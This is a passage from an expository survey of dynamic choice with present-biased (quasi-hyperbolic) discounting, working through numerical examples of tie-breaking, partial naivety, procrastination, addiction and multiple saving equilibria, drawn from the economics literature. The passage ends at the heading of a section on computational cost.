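Breaking ties in favour of the earlier self goes back to Strotz. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, describes consistent planning as backward induction with an added rule that the preferences held at the previous decision settle any tie. Siniscalchi separates this rule from sophistication. A sophisticated planner is indifferent to the removal of options that its later self would definitely reject, but this leaves open what happens when the later self has no preference. A second axiom covers that case by requiring the planner to value the problem as if it could commit, one step ahead, to any of the tied actions. Siniscalchi accepts that this is optimistic.

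The rule refers to the decision just before because earlier selves may disagree. Suppose that switching from one tied action to another changes the next three rewards by −5.5, 31 and −30. With weights 1/(1+t), the switch is worth 0 to the acting self, 1/12 to the self one step earlier, and −1/12 to the self one step before that. Earlier quasi-hyperbolic selves never disagree in this way, because they all weight these rewards in the same proportions.

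In the lecture notes on doing a task once, Sarver assumes that an indifferent planner acts right away. Earlier selves also want this when the task has an immediate cost, because they give that cost less weight relative to the benefits. When the task brings an immediate reward, they would rather the later self waited.

Loyalty to an earlier plan could justify breaking ties in the earlier self's favour, while slight extra impatience could justify the opposite. The stated payoffs include neither motive. Megiddo suggests that tie-breaking might depend on the past, so that an indifferent player favours another only if that player has treated it well. None of these rules removes the jump, because they apply only when x is exactly 2.

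### Slight errors about one's own bias

A sophisticated planner must also know how biased its later selves will be. O'Donoghue and Rabin model people who know they will be biased but underestimate by how much. Such a partially naive planner has a present bias of β but expects its later selves to have a milder one, β̂, between β and 1. The planner's behaviour can jump when β̂ passes a value at which one of these imagined later selves would be indifferent.

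Sarver applies this to the student whose true β is 1/2 and whose term paper takes an effort of 3, 5, 8 or 13, depending on the period.

| β̂ | First-period prediction if the student waits | Period of writing | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | will write in period 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.62 | will write in period 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.63 | will write in period 2 | 4 | 13 |

With β̂ = 0.62, the student thinks that the third-period self would write, since 8 is less than 0.62 × 13. The student therefore expects the second-period self to wait, since 5 is more than 0.62 × 8. Waiting now would then lead to an effort of 8, which counts as 4 now, so the student writes at once, with an effort of 3. With β̂ = 0.63, the student expects every later self to write as soon as it can, and so waits one period. The student believes the same in each later period, and so keeps waiting until the deadline. A slightly more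 accurate belief can also make the outcome worse, since the student with β̂ = 0.61 puts in more effort than the one with β̂ = 0.62.

Sarver proves that in any given problem of this kind, a planner whose β̂ is close enough to β behaves exactly like a sophisticated one. The proof relies on the convention that an indifferent planner acts. Suppose instead that an indifferent planner waits, β is 1/2, and writing takes an effort of 5 in the first period, 8 in the second or 16 in the third. A sophisticated planner knows that it would wait in the second period, so it writes in the first, with an effort of 5. If β̂ is even slightly above 1/2, the planner expects to write in the second period, with an effort of 8, so it waits. In the second period it is indifferent, so it waits again and writes in the third, with an effort of 16.

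How close β̂ must be to β also depends on the problem. Suppose the effort a task requires starts at 1 and grows by 98 percent a period over eleven periods, with β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.51. Before the deadline, the planner always prefers to leave the task to the next period, since 0.5 × 1.98 is just below 1, and expects the next self to do it, since 0.51 × 1.98 is just above 1. It therefore waits until the deadline, when the effort is about 926, whereas a sophisticated planner does the task in the first period with an effort of 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove two similar results for a person who can choose from several tasks and has no deadline. For a fixed set of tasks worth doing, someone close enough to sophisticated eventually does one. But for any error in β̂, however small, there is a set of tasks from which the person never does any.

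Asheim (2008), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, argues that the break is even sharper if the planner randomises. Asheim's example has no deadline. The task costs 1 when done and pays 5 one stage later, with β = 1/2 and δ = 4/5. Doing it now is worth −1 + 2 = 1, doing it one stage later is worth 1.2, and doing it two stages later is worth 0.96. In one solution, a sophisticated planner does the task with probability 1/2 at every stage, which makes waiting also worth 1.

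Suppose the planner thinks that its later selves will have a slightly milder bias, β̂, and will randomise because they are indifferent. An imagined later self is indifferent if −1 + 4β̂ = β̂V, where V is the long-run value of waiting, so V = 4 − 1/β̂. The actual self gets −1 + 4β from acting and βV = 4β − β/β̂ from waiting. Since β/β̂ is below 1, it strictly prefers to wait, at this stage and at every later one. Even the smallest such error therefore changes a probability of 1/2 per stage into permanent delay. The rarity of ties doesn't help here, because a self that randomises must be indifferent.

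O'Donoghue and Rabin mention this possibility but consider such randomised behaviour unrealistic, and note that a long problem with a deadline would rule it out. Asheim proposes a different definition of partial naivety, in which the planner believes there is some probability that its present preferences will persist to the next stage. In the example, the chance of doing the task then falls continuously from 1/2 to 0 as this probability rises from 0 to 1/2. Whether a slight error causes a jump therefore depends partly on how one models the error.

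Such errors matter when people choose their own commitments. In the original gym example, with a benefit of 30, a penalty of just over 1 for skipping exercise is enough to make the planner exercise. A planner that slightly underestimates its later reluctance might choose a penalty of 0.98. It would then buy the membership, skip the exercise and pay the penalty, an outcome worth about −1.5 at the start instead of the 1 it expected. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered low-income people a savings account in which they chose their own plan and their own penalty for missing it. Savings rose substantially on average, but 55 percent of clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they may have chosen penalties too small to overcome their lack of self-control. In support of this, people who scored higher on measures of sophistication were less likely to open an account or default,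 and chose larger penalties. But the default rate alone doesn't show that slight errors were responsible, since large errors or unexpected expenses may also lead people to default.

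## Open-ended problems with rival solutions

If a sophisticated planner's problem has a last period, it can have several solutions only if some self is indifferent between two actions. Without a last period, there can be several solutions even when every self strictly prefers what it does, because backward induction has no last self to start from. Each choice then depends on a prediction about later choices, and more than one set of predictions can turn out to be correct.

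### A chore with no deadline

Suppose a chore takes 10 units of effort on the day the planner does it, and each day of delay adds 1.1 to a late fee that the planner pays afterwards. β is 0.5 and δ is 1. To the planner, doing the chore today counts as 10, and doing it d days from now counts as half of 10 + 1.1d, which is 5 + 0.55d. That is 9.95 for a nine-day wait and 10.5 for a ten-day wait. A self will put the chore off if it expects a later self to do it within nine days, and will otherwise do it at once.

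"Do it on every tenth day" is a solution. On a scheduled day, skipping the chore would mean waiting ten days, so the planner does it. On any other day, the next scheduled day is at most nine days off, so the planner waits. "Always do it today" is not a solution, because today's self would rather leave the chore to tomorrow's self, at a cost of 5.55. "Never do it" is not a solution either, because the fee would grow without limit.

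The cycle can start on any of ten days, so there are ten solutions, one for each finishing day from day 0 to day 9. The chore is always done before the later scheduled days, but those days determine what each self expects if it skips.

| Day the planner does the chore | Cost to the self on day 0 | Cost without present bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.55 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 7.75 | 15.5 |
| 9 | 9.95 | 19.9 |

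There are no other solutions without randomisation. If two consecutive scheduled days were less than ten days apart, the self on the first would wait for the second. If they were more than ten days apart, the self on the day after the first would face a wait of at least ten days, and would do the chore that day instead.

The self on day 0 would most like the chore to be done on day 1, but it can't choose which solution its later selves follow. If it correctly predicts that they will leave the chore until day 9, it can only choose between doing it now, a burden of 10, and waiting, a burden of 9.95. Moving to another of the ten solutions would always make some self worse off. For example, the self on day 1 would rather leave the chore until day 9, a burden of 9.4, than do it on day 1, a burden of 10.

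O'Donoghue and Rabin derive this pattern for any single task with an immediate cost and lasting benefits. They define the planner's tolerance as the longest delay it prefers to acting now, and show that the planner must be willing to act at intervals exactly one period longer than this tolerance. In their illustration the tolerance is two periods, so there are three solutions. They emphasise that none of these solutions relies on rewards or punishments, unlike the rule "exercise as long as you have never skipped". Each cyclical solution is also the limit of what the planner would do given a sequence of ever later deadlines.

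All ten solutions also remain if the daily fee is anywhere between 1 and 1.11, so they don't depend on a numerical coincidence. A smaller fee produces more solutions. At 0.11 a day, the tolerance is 90 days and there are 91 solutions. The greatest possible total cost is still 19.9, because a self tolerates a delay only while half of the total cost is below 10. For a planner without present bias, the only solution is to do the chore immediately, because any delay would add to the cost.

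### Randomising from day to day

Until the chore is done, the planner's situation is the same every day, so a stationary solution must give the same probability of doing it every day. That probability can be neither 0 nor 1, for the reasons given above. If each later self does the chore with probability p, a self that waits can expect it to be done in another 1/p days. Waiting then costs 5 + 0.55/p, which equals 10 when p is 0.11. At that value each self is indifferent between doing the chore and waiting, so it is willing to do the chore with that same probability.

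In this solution the planner finishes the chore on about day 8 on average, but there is a 3 percent chance that it doesn't do the chore in the first 30 days. In a cyclical solution it always finishes by day 9.

O'Donoghue and Rabin describe such a solution in a footnote and conjecture that it is the only one with randomisation. The chore is a counterexample. The planner could instead do it only on every second day, with probability 0.22 each time. On those days the expected wait is again 2/0.22, or about 9.1 days, so the self is indifferent. On the days between, the expected wait is about 8.1 days, so the self strictly prefers to wait. The intervals can also be unequal, as long as none is longer than nine days and the probability on each chosen day is 0.11 times the number of days since the previous one. If the planner chooses days 3, 5 and 12, for example, the probability is 0.22 on day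 5 and 0.77 on day 12. There are therefore infinitely many randomised solutions, and the same construction works when δ is slightly below 1, as in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model.

Only one solution here is stationary, and it has a probability of 0.11 every day. *Markov decision processes with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2020) proves that each problem in a large class with such discounting has a stationary solution that randomises between at most two actions in each state. But the theorem doesn't imply that a problem has only one such solution.

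### A recurring temptation

Skalse and Abate give a similar example, called Tempt, for hyperbolic discounting. The planner can go up or down. Going up gives an immediate reward of 1. Two steps later the planner faces the same choice again with probability 0.99, and otherwise the problem ends with no further reward. Going down leads to a single reward of 100, which arrives 29 steps after the choice. A reward t steps away has weight 1/(1+t), so going down is worth 100/30 = 3.333 at the time of the choice.

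The problem will end sooner or later, but it has no fixed last date because the planner may get any number of further chances to choose. Let f(k) be the value of going up now and at the following k − 1 visits, and then going down. It is

f(k) = 1 + 0.99/3 + 0.99²/5 + ... + 0.99ᵏ⁻¹/(2k − 1) + 0.99ᵏ × 100/(30 + 2k).

The terms before the last are the small rewards, weighted by their delay and by the probability that the problem has not ended. The last term is the value of the large reward.

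| Visits until the planner goes down (k) | Value of going up now |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.094 |
| 3 | 4.221 |
| 10 | 3.904 |
| 20 | 3.564 |
| 33 | 3.338 |
| 34 | 3.326 |
| Never goes down | 3.008 |

If later selves would always go up, the current self would go down, because going down is worth 3.333 and going up only 3.008. If the next self would go down, the current self would rather go up once more for the small reward and leave going down to its successor. So neither "always up" nor "always down", the only stationary policies without randomisation, is a solution.

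Tempt has solutions that never randomise, contrary to Skalse and Abate's conclusion that all its solutions do, including those that depend on the past. In one, the planner goes down on every 34th visit and up on all others. On a visit scheduled for going down, going up would be worth f(34) = 3.326, less than the 3.333 from going down, so the planner goes down. On any other visit, the next scheduled visit is between 1 and 33 visits away, and going up is worth at least f(33) = 3.338, so the planner goes up. The policy therefore passes the one-action test after every history. As with the chore, the cycle can start at any point, so there are 34 versions.

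In their proof, Skalse and Abate consider a planner that goes down after some history. They value going up instead at about 4.125, assuming that the planner would go down at its next visit. A stationary planner would do so, but a planner that counts its visits might not, so their result holds only for stationary policies. Tempt also meets the conditions of Lattimore and Hutter's existence theorem, so it must have a solution without randomisation.

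In the stationary randomised solution, the planner goes down with a probability of about 0.013 at each visit. It reaches the reward of 100 about 57 percent of the time, because the problem often ends first. In the 34 cyclical solutions, it reaches the reward 72 to 100 percent of the time, depending on when it first goes down.

### Addictive and virtuous solutions

In both the chore and Tempt, a cyclical solution needs a planner that keeps track of the date or counts its visits. Vieille and Weibull (2009) show in *Multiple solutions under quasi-exponential discounting* that a planner whose actions depend only on its current state can also have several solutions, even with few states and actions. (Quasi-exponential is another name for quasi-hyperbolic.) They give examples in which an "addictive" solution exists alongside a "virtuous" one. They also prove that several solutions with different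 payoffs exist on an open set of problems, so small changes to the numbers in such a problem still leave more than one solution.

This can happen in a problem with two states. Each day a person is either clean or hooked, and chooses whether to use a drug. Abstaining makes them clean the next day, and using makes them hooked. A clean person gets a utility of 1 from abstaining and 3 from using. A hooked person gets −6 from abstaining, because of withdrawal, and 0 from using. β is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, so the weight on tomorrow is 0.45.

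A hooked person uses in both of the following solutions. The solutions differ in what a clean person does.

| What later selves do when clean | Value of abstaining today when clean | Value of using today when clean | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 1 + 0.45 × 10 = 5.5 | 3 + 0.45 × 0 = 3 | Abstain |
| Use | 1 + 0.45 × 3 = 2.35 | 3 + 0.45 × 0 = 3 | Use |

Here 10 is the long-run value of abstaining every day, 3 is the long-run value of being clean tomorrow and then using, and 0 is the long-run value of being hooked. Abstaining today is worthwhile for someone who expects to abstain tomorrow, because it keeps them clean in the long run. Someone who expects to give in tomorrow would gain only one more clean day by abstaining, which isn't enough to make it worthwhile. A hooked person would get −1.5 from quitting in the virtuous solution and −4.65 in the addictive one, so they keep using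 in both.

In a third stationary solution, which lies between these, a clean person abstains with probability 0.72 each day. Abstaining and using are then both worth 3, and the person usually becomes hooked within a few days.

In all of these solutions, the person's choice depends only on whether they are clean or hooked. The virtuous and addictive solutions don't rely on ties. With the other numbers fixed, both exist when the utility from using while clean is between about 1.82 and 5.5. Below that range only the virtuous one exists, and above it only the addictive one. Present bias causes the overlap, since with β equal to 1 the person would abstain when clean and quit when hooked.

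Every self ranks these two solutions the same way, which is not true of the solutions to the chore. If the person starts clean, the virtuous solution is worth 5.5 to each self, while the addictive one is worth 3 to the first day's self and 0 to every later self. But no self can move from one solution to the other on its own. If a clean self expects the next one to use, abstaining reduces its own payoff from 3 to 2.35.

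The effect of foresight depends on which solution the planner follows. In this example, a naive person who starts clean abstains. They believe they would quit tomorrow if they used today, so they value using at 4.35 and abstaining at 5.5. A sophisticated person also abstains in the virtuous solution but becomes hooked in the addictive one. O'Donoghue and Rabin's model of addiction produced the surprising result that people who fully understand their self-control problems are more prone to addiction than people who are unaware of them. López (2004), in *Addiction and Self-Control*, traces this result to the solution O'Donoghue and Rabin selected, and finds other stationary solutions that are better for the planner and do not produce it.

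In *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, Dong (2025) studies a more gradual version, in which a consumer with quasi-hyperbolic discounting chooses how much of a harmful good to use each period. Past use leaves a stock that decays over time, and a higher stock makes further use more attractive but lowers utility overall. The consumer's choice depends only on this stock.

Some solutions have a "bright line", a level of the stock at which behaviour changes sharply. A consumer who starts below the line never goes above it, while one who goes even slightly over it drifts to a permanently higher level of use. The current self therefore has a strong reason to hold back, since a small excess would change what all later selves do. Dong proves that without a bright line the consumer ends up using excessively, even from a low starting stock. A bright line can keep use low if the starting stock is low enough.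 Under further conditions, every solution without a bright line is worse for the consumer's successive selves than some solution with one, when the initial stock is near or above the line.

Dong offers this as an explanation of why a minor lapse often leads to a full relapse, but that pattern alone doesn't establish that people follow such a solution. Dong mentions a different model, by Bernheim and Rangel, in which people with consistent preferences consume impulsively when something in their surroundings triggers a craving. If a bright line allows moderate use, an unexpected shock can push the consumer over it and start a relapse. Dong finds that a line at complete abstinence doesn't have this weakness.

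### Repeated decisions with one solution

A problem with no final period can still have only one solution. In *Uniqueness in Infinitely Repeated Decision Problems*, Vieille and Weibull (2002) consider a planner who faces the same set of actions in every period, where each action affects utility only in the period it is taken. Each self maximises a weighted sum of present and future utilities, with weights whose sum is finite. If one action gives more utility than any other, the obvious solution is to choose it every time. They prove that this is the only solution under two conditions.

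- There is a lower limit on the utility the planner can get in a period.
- The ratio between the weights of successive periods never falls as the delay grows. In other words, the planner is at least as patient about the distant future as about the near future.

Exponential, quasi-hyperbolic and hyperbolic discounting all meet the second condition. The theorem does not cover the hyperbolic weights 1/(1+kt), because their sum is infinite, but it does cover steeper hyperbolas such as 1/(1+kt)².

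The proof shows that any other solution would require ever larger losses. Scale the weights to add up to 1, and let f₀ be the weight on the current period. Suppose that in some solution a self falls short of the highest possible value by s. It could have taken the best action now, which would have removed any loss in the current period. Since this would not have made it better off, the later periods must then have been bad enough to cancel the benefit. The average shortfall over the future after this change must therefore be at least s/(1 − f₀).

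Under the condition on patience, the current self's valuation of the future is a weighted average of the valuations that later selves make when their turn comes. At least one later self must therefore have a shortfall of s/(1 − f₀) or more by its own valuation. That self is also following a solution, so the same argument applies to it. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, each round multiplies the shortfall by at least 1.22. A shortfall of 1 percent of the range between the worst and best utilities would exceed the whole range after 23 rounds, which is impossible.

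Without a lower limit on utility, even an exponential planner can have many solutions. In Vieille and Weibull's example, the planner can choose any consumption above 0 and up to 1, and utility is the logarithm of consumption. Utility is therefore at most 0 but has no lower limit. Suppose the plan is for the first self to accept a utility of −1. If it takes 0 instead, the next self is to accept −2. If that self also refuses, the one after it is to accept −4, and the sacrifice keeps doubling until a self complies. All later selves then take 0.

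With δ = 0.9, the first self loses 1 by complying and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 by refusing, so it complies. Every later self called on to sacrifice faces the same comparison with larger losses. The first self therefore makes a pointless sacrifice in a solution where every self strictly prefers to do its part. The results showing that an exponential planner has a single value assume bounded utilities, which would end this sequence of threats.

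The theorem also depends on each self maximising a weighted sum of utilities. In another of Vieille and Weibull's examples, each self also cares about the worst period in the near future, and many solutions exist even though utility has a lower limit and no self is indifferent about carrying out a punishment.

Many open-ended problems fall outside the theorem because today's action changes tomorrow's situation. Doing the chore removes the need to do it again, and using a drug makes it harder to abstain the next day. In the daily exercise example, utility on any day depends on whether the planner exercised the day before.

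## Saving problems with a continuum of solutions

Economists have studied sophisticated planners most closely in the problem of deciding how much wealth to consume now and how much to save. Today's saving determines tomorrow's wealth, so Vieille and Weibull's uniqueness theorem for repeated decisions does not apply. Krusell and Smith proved that their quasi-hyperbolic consumer can have a continuum of solutions, which differ in where wealth settles and how it gets there. All are stationary, so the consumer's choices don't depend on the date or on past lapses.

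### A staircase of saving levels

In Krusell and Smith's model, where capital k yields f(k), the saving rule is a step function. It uses a level k̄ at which the consumer is to settle and a rising sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, ... that converges to k̄. A consumer whose capital is at least s₀ but below s₁ saves s₁, one whose capital is at least s₁ but below s₂ saves s₂, and so on. A consumer with k̄ or slightly more saves k̄.

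The steps must be spaced so that someone with exactly sₙ is indifferent between staying there and climbing to the next step:

u(f(sₙ) − sₙ) + βδV(sₙ) = u(f(sₙ) − sₙ₊₁) + βδV(sₙ₊₁).

As before, V is the value that the current self attaches to the capital it hands on.

Suppose β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 and utility is the logarithm of consumption. Each dollar saved becomes $1.20 in the next period, there is no other income, and the rules of the savings account keep capital between $100,000 and $104,000. One solution has k̄ = $101,000 and s₀ = $100,000. The next steps are at about $100,287, $100,492, $100,639 and $100,744, so each increase is a little over 70 percent of the previous one.

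If the self with exactly $100,000 saves $100,001, the next self will still save $100,287 and will spend the extra $1.20. Today's self values that spending at 0.665 × $1.20, or about 80 cents, so it loses about 20 cents by saving the extra dollar. Each further dollar adds the same loss, and the total reaches about $58 just below $100,287.

At $100,287 the next self moves up a step and saves $100,492, spending $205 less than it would have on the lower step. The next self is indifferent to this change, but today's self welcomes it because it wants its successor to save more. At any such tie, the earlier self's value jumps by δ(1 − β)Δ, where Δ is the immediate utility the next self gives up. Here the jump is worth 0.285 × 205, or about $58, which cancels the loss.

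Saving slightly more or less than the rule requires doesn't help, because the next self would spend any small excess, and a small shortfall would put it one step behind. Larger departures fail because giving up a dollar hurts less when one has more to spend. Someone with $100,100 is richer than the person who is indifferent between saving $100,000 and $100,287, so they prefer to save $100,287. But they are poorer than the person who is indifferent between saving $100,287 and $100,492, so they prefer $100,287 to $100,492 as well.

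### The returns that allow it

Krusell and Smith's theorem applies to any k̄ at which the marginal return on capital, f′(k̄), satisfies

1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ) < f′(k̄) < 1/(βδ).

If the return is above the upper limit, today's self would save an extra dollar even if the next self were sure to spend all the proceeds, so it would not stop at the edge of a step. The lower limit comes from the spacing of the steps. Near k̄, the ratio of each rise to the one before must be (1 − βδf′(k̄))/(δ(1 − β)), which is 0.709 in the example. The steps converge only if this ratio is below 1, which requires a return above the lower limit. At the lower limit itself, a self is indifferent between spending a dollar and leaving it invested forever so that later selves can spend the interest.

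With δ = 0.95, the interval depends on present bias as follows.

| β | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.105 | 2.105 |
| 0.7 | 1.075 | 1.504 |
| 0.9 | 1.058 | 1.170 |
| 0.99 | 1.053 | 1.063 |
| 1 | 1.053 | 1.053 |

When β = 1, both limits equal 1/δ and the interval is empty. The jump δ(1 − β)Δ also vanishes, so a self gains nothing by pushing its successor up a step. The staircase therefore depends on disagreement between selves. Krusell and Smith compare this with the familiar case of an exponential consumer who faces a constant return of exactly 1/δ and is content to stay at any level of wealth. For a quasi-hyperbolic consumer, any level can be a resting point over a range of returns.

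### The same circumstances and different saving

The savings account in the example has another solution, in which every self saves $100,000 whatever it has. Suppose two people each start with capital of $101,000, which grows to $121,200. One follows the staircase, spending $20,200 in every period and keeping the $101,000 forever. The other follows the new solution, spending $21,200 in the first period and $20,000 in every later one. They have the same preferences and opportunities, and each correctly predicts what their own later selves will do.

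All of the second person's selves would be better off under the staircase. The first self can't bring this about, because the next self would spend anything above $100,000. In this respect the second person is like the drug user in the addictive solution.

Solutions with the same resting point can still take different paths to it, because the starting point s₀ can be anywhere within some distance below k̄, and each choice gives a different staircase. Two people who will eventually hold the same wealth may therefore save different amounts along the way.

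Krusell and Smith's theorem also covers production with diminishing returns. Suppose output is k^0.36, capital is fully used up each period, and β and δ are as before. The marginal return then lies in the required interval for any capital stock between 0.107 and 0.181, so the largest possible long-run stock is 69 percent greater than the smallest. Krusell and Smith suspect that the same construction would work for governments that choose fiscal or monetary policy and can't bind their successors.

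However, the theorem establishes a solution only on an interval from s₀ to a point somewhat above k̄. It does not show that the rule can be extended to people free to hold any amount of wealth. With the preferences and return in the example, the flat part above k̄ can extend to about 4.2 percent above it. Someone richer than that would not want to run their capital down to k̄ in a single period.

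### Smooth saving rules

Staircases have jumps, so one might hope to avoid the multiplicity by considering only smooth rules. If the rule g is smooth and the consumer's choice is not at a limit, the two equations for V and the current self's choice imply

u′(c) = δu′(c′)[βf′(k′) + (1 − β)g′(k′)],

where c′ is consumption in the next period. The term g′(k′) is the amount by which the next self's saving rises when it receives one more unit of capital. It appears because today's self would rather the next self saved an extra dollar than spent it. For an exponential consumer the term drops out, and the equation becomes the standard condition for optimal saving.

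Harris and Laibson (2001), in *Dynamic Choices of Hyperbolic Consumers*, derived a relation of this kind for a consumer with uncertain income and a borrowing constraint. The consumer behaves as if its discount rate rises with the share of an extra dollar that the next self will spend. The discount factor is βδ if the next self will spend the whole dollar and δ if it will save it all. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, these factors correspond to continuously compounded discount rates of 41 and 5 percent, the range that Harris and Laibson report for their example.

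At a resting point, consumption is constant and the equation becomes

1 = δ[βf′(k̄) + (1 − β)g′(k̄)].

The steady-state condition has two unknowns, the level k̄ and the slope of the saving rule there. A slope of 0 gives a return of 1/(βδ), and a slope of 1 gives 1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ). Slopes between 0 and 1 give exactly the interval in Krusell and Smith's theorem. An exponential consumer's steady state doesn't depend on the slope, so the return alone determines it.

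In *Indeterminacy in a log–linearized neoclassical growth model with quasi-geometric discounting*, Maliar and Maliar (2006) found the same interval when they replaced the model's equations with log-linear approximations. Every capital stock in the interval could be a resting point. Each resting point had one approximate saving rule without productivity shocks and a continuum of them with shocks. They concluded that the method was unsuitable for this model because they believed the original model had only one interior solution.

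That solution is known exactly when utility is logarithmic, output is k^α and capital is fully used up each period. The consumer saves a share βδα/(1 − δα + βδα) of output. With α = 0.36 and the usual β and δ, the share is 26.7 percent and capital settles at 0.127. A consumer who discounts exponentially with the same δ would save 34.2 percent.

Maliar and Maliar (2015), in *Ruling Out Multiplicity of Smooth Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, trace the difficulty to the original equation. Because it contains both the saving rule and the rule's slope, it is a differential equation, and its solutions include an arbitrary constant D. In the case just described, they substitute the known V into the equation for V's slope and find that consumption can equal the known formula plus D times a negative power of capital, k. This extra term grows without limit as capital approaches zero, so requiring zero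 consumption at zero capital forces D to be 0.

This argument is weaker than Krusell and Smith's theorem. The equation is only a necessary condition for a smooth solution of the game, so a rule that satisfies it may still fail the one-action test. In the example, the current self has only one best level of saving under the known V, which corresponds to D = 0, so the other formulas are not solutions with that V. Maliar and Maliar show that the equation alone does not determine behaviour, but they do not establish a continuum of smooth solutions to the game.

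### Why a limit on debt causes jumps

In some saving problems, every stationary solution without randomisation has a jump. Chatterjee and Eyigungor (2015), in *Continuous Markov Equilibria with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, prove this for a consumer with constant income, power or logarithmic utility, and a constant return of 1/δ. The consumer also faces a debt limit that keeps net wealth, including the present value of future income, above a positive amount. The return of 1/δ is just below Krusell and Smith's interval, so the jumps have a different cause.

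Suppose the consumer has logarithmic utility and the same β and δ, earns 100 each period, and can't borrow. A unit of savings costs 0.95 now and pays 1 in the next period. If the consumer has savings of up to 42.9, they spend them all immediately. With slightly more, they spread the spending over two periods, and each extra unit of savings raises the amount they keep for the second period by 0.42.

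If the saving rule had no jumps, someone with savings of 144.8 would leave exactly 42.9 to their next self. The next self would save nothing from each unit below 42.9, but 0.42 of each unit just above it. Today's self wants the next self to save more, so it values the next unit above 42.9 about 17 percent more than the last unit below it. It would therefore leave more than 42.9, which contradicts the supposed rule.

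The jump can create a resting point above the limit, which in this example is at savings of about 113.7. A consumer with that amount can keep it for ever and spend 105.7 per period. A consumer with 113 reduces their savings to 29.5 and then to zero. The richer consumer keeps their savings constant because, if they let them fall even slightly, their next self would spend most of what remained. For consumers with more savings, 113.7 acts like a new lower limit, so further resting points can arise above it in the same way.

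Chatterjee and Eyigungor's theorem is consistent with the existence of smooth solutions, which allow wealth to come arbitrarily close to zero. Chatterjee and Eyigungor cite one that Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith found for logarithmic utility and a constant return R. Each period it multiplies net wealth by Rβδ/(1 − δ + βδ). With R = 1/δ and β = 0.7, net wealth falls by 2.1 percent a period. The lower limit on wealth eliminates this solution even for people whose wealth is far above the limit. This also causes problems for computation, because a computer's list of possible wealth levels has a lowest entry.

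### Lotteries and uncertain income

A consumer at a jump would like to gamble. The consumer with savings of 113.7 is indifferent between keeping those savings while spending 105.7 and reducing them to 29.8 while spending 185.4. Suppose a lender offers a fair lottery that lets them spend 145.5 today and gives them savings of either 113.7 or 29.8 next period, with equal probability. The expected value of the future is the same as if they tossed a coin between the two plans, but today's spending is certain. With logarithmic utility, the lottery is worth as much to them as 4 percent more spending today.

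Chatterjee and Eyigungor prove that if consumers can use such lotteries and their savings have an upper bound, a solution exists in which consumption and average saving change continuously with wealth. In their numerical example, the resting points above the debt limit disappear. Because lotteries change the consumer's opportunities, the result does not show how someone without access to them would behave.

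Whether the model includes lotteries matters for policy. Chatterjee and Eyigungor calculate how well off a consumer with no savings would be under different debt limits. With lotteries, welfare rises and then falls as the limit loosens, because some borrowing satisfies the present self but too much lets later selves overspend. Without lotteries, welfare falls after the first peak but rises again in places, because changing the limit moves the resting points.

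Uncertain income can also smooth the saving rule, though not always. Harris and Laibson proved that the rule is continuous if income comes from a distribution with a continuous density and β is close enough to 1. In Chatterjee and Eyigungor's computations with β = 0.98, some jumps remain when the standard deviation of income is 1 percent of its average, and none are visible at 2 percent. With β = 0.96, jumps appear even at 2 percent.

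Whether saving rules are erratic also depends on the length of a period. *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) cites a finding by Laibson and Maxted that erratic rules disappear from a standard model when its periods are shorter than about two weeks. The continuous-time model that Harris and Laibson (2004) propose in *Instantaneous Gratification* has only one solution, and its policy is continuous.

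### Conclusions that hold in every solution

When a model has several solutions, some predictions may still be the same in all of them. In Chatterjee and Eyigungor's model without lotteries, for example, the consumer never adds to their wealth in any stationary solution. Suppose a self did add to it. That self could instead keep wealth constant for one period and leave the next self, in the same position, to do the saving. Today's self dislikes saving at this return whoever does it, but present bias makes it dislike its own saving more. It would therefore gain by delaying, so a rule that has it save now is not a solution. Solutions can still differ in how quickly the consumer runs wealth down and the level at which they stop.

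Cao and Werning (2018), in *Saving and Dissaving with Hyperbolic Discounting*, give conditions under which either every stationary solution has the consumer saving at all wealth levels or every one has the consumer running wealth down at all wealth levels. A simple comparison between the interest rate and the consumer's impatience determines which case holds.

Under the smooth rule for logarithmic utility, wealth grows if R is above 1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ) and shrinks if R is below it. This threshold is also the lower limit of Krusell and Smith's interval. With the savings account's return of 1.2, wealth would grow by 11.6 percent every period. Under the staircase for the same return, people with less than $101,000 save, while people with more run their capital down. Where Cao and Werning's conditions hold, a rule that mixes saving and running down capital in this way can't be a solution for someone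 free to choose any level of wealth. It can be a solution only if something confines wealth to a limited range, as the rules of the account do.

An analyst who knows the interest rate and the consumer's impatience may therefore be able to predict the direction of saving without knowing which solution the consumer follows. The amount saved each period is harder to predict, since Cao and Werning's result allows it to differ between solutions.

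A finite horizon can remove the multiplicity. Groneck and colleagues study a consumer who lives off a fixed sum for a known number of periods, with power utility and any positive discount weights, and this problem has a unique solution. Whatever the discount weights, a sophisticated consumer saves at least as large a share of wealth in every period as a naive one with the same preferences if θ, which measures resistance to shifting consumption between periods, is above 1, and at most as large a share if θ is below 1.

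When θ equals 1 (logarithmic utility), the two save the same share, as Pollak showed in 1968, so an observer can't tell from their saving whether they foresee their own inconsistency. The comparison depends on each self at a given age consuming the same fraction of its wealth, however much it has inherited. Groneck and colleagues show that the comparison no longer holds in general once the consumer has risky labour income or can't borrow.

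## How hard it is to compute a solution

To predict a sophisticated planner's behaviour, an analyst needs at least one solution of the game among its selves. How hard it is to find one depends mainly on whether the problem has a last date and how far off that date is. Finding every solution is a separate and often much larger task.

| Task | Usual method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, near deadline | Backward induction | None |
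| One solution, very distant deadline | Backward induction | The number of dates can be enormous |
| One solution, no deadline | Repeated updating of a guess | The guesses may never settle |
| All solutions | Search through combinations | There may be exponentially many |

Computer scientists usually consider a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

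### The cost of backward induction

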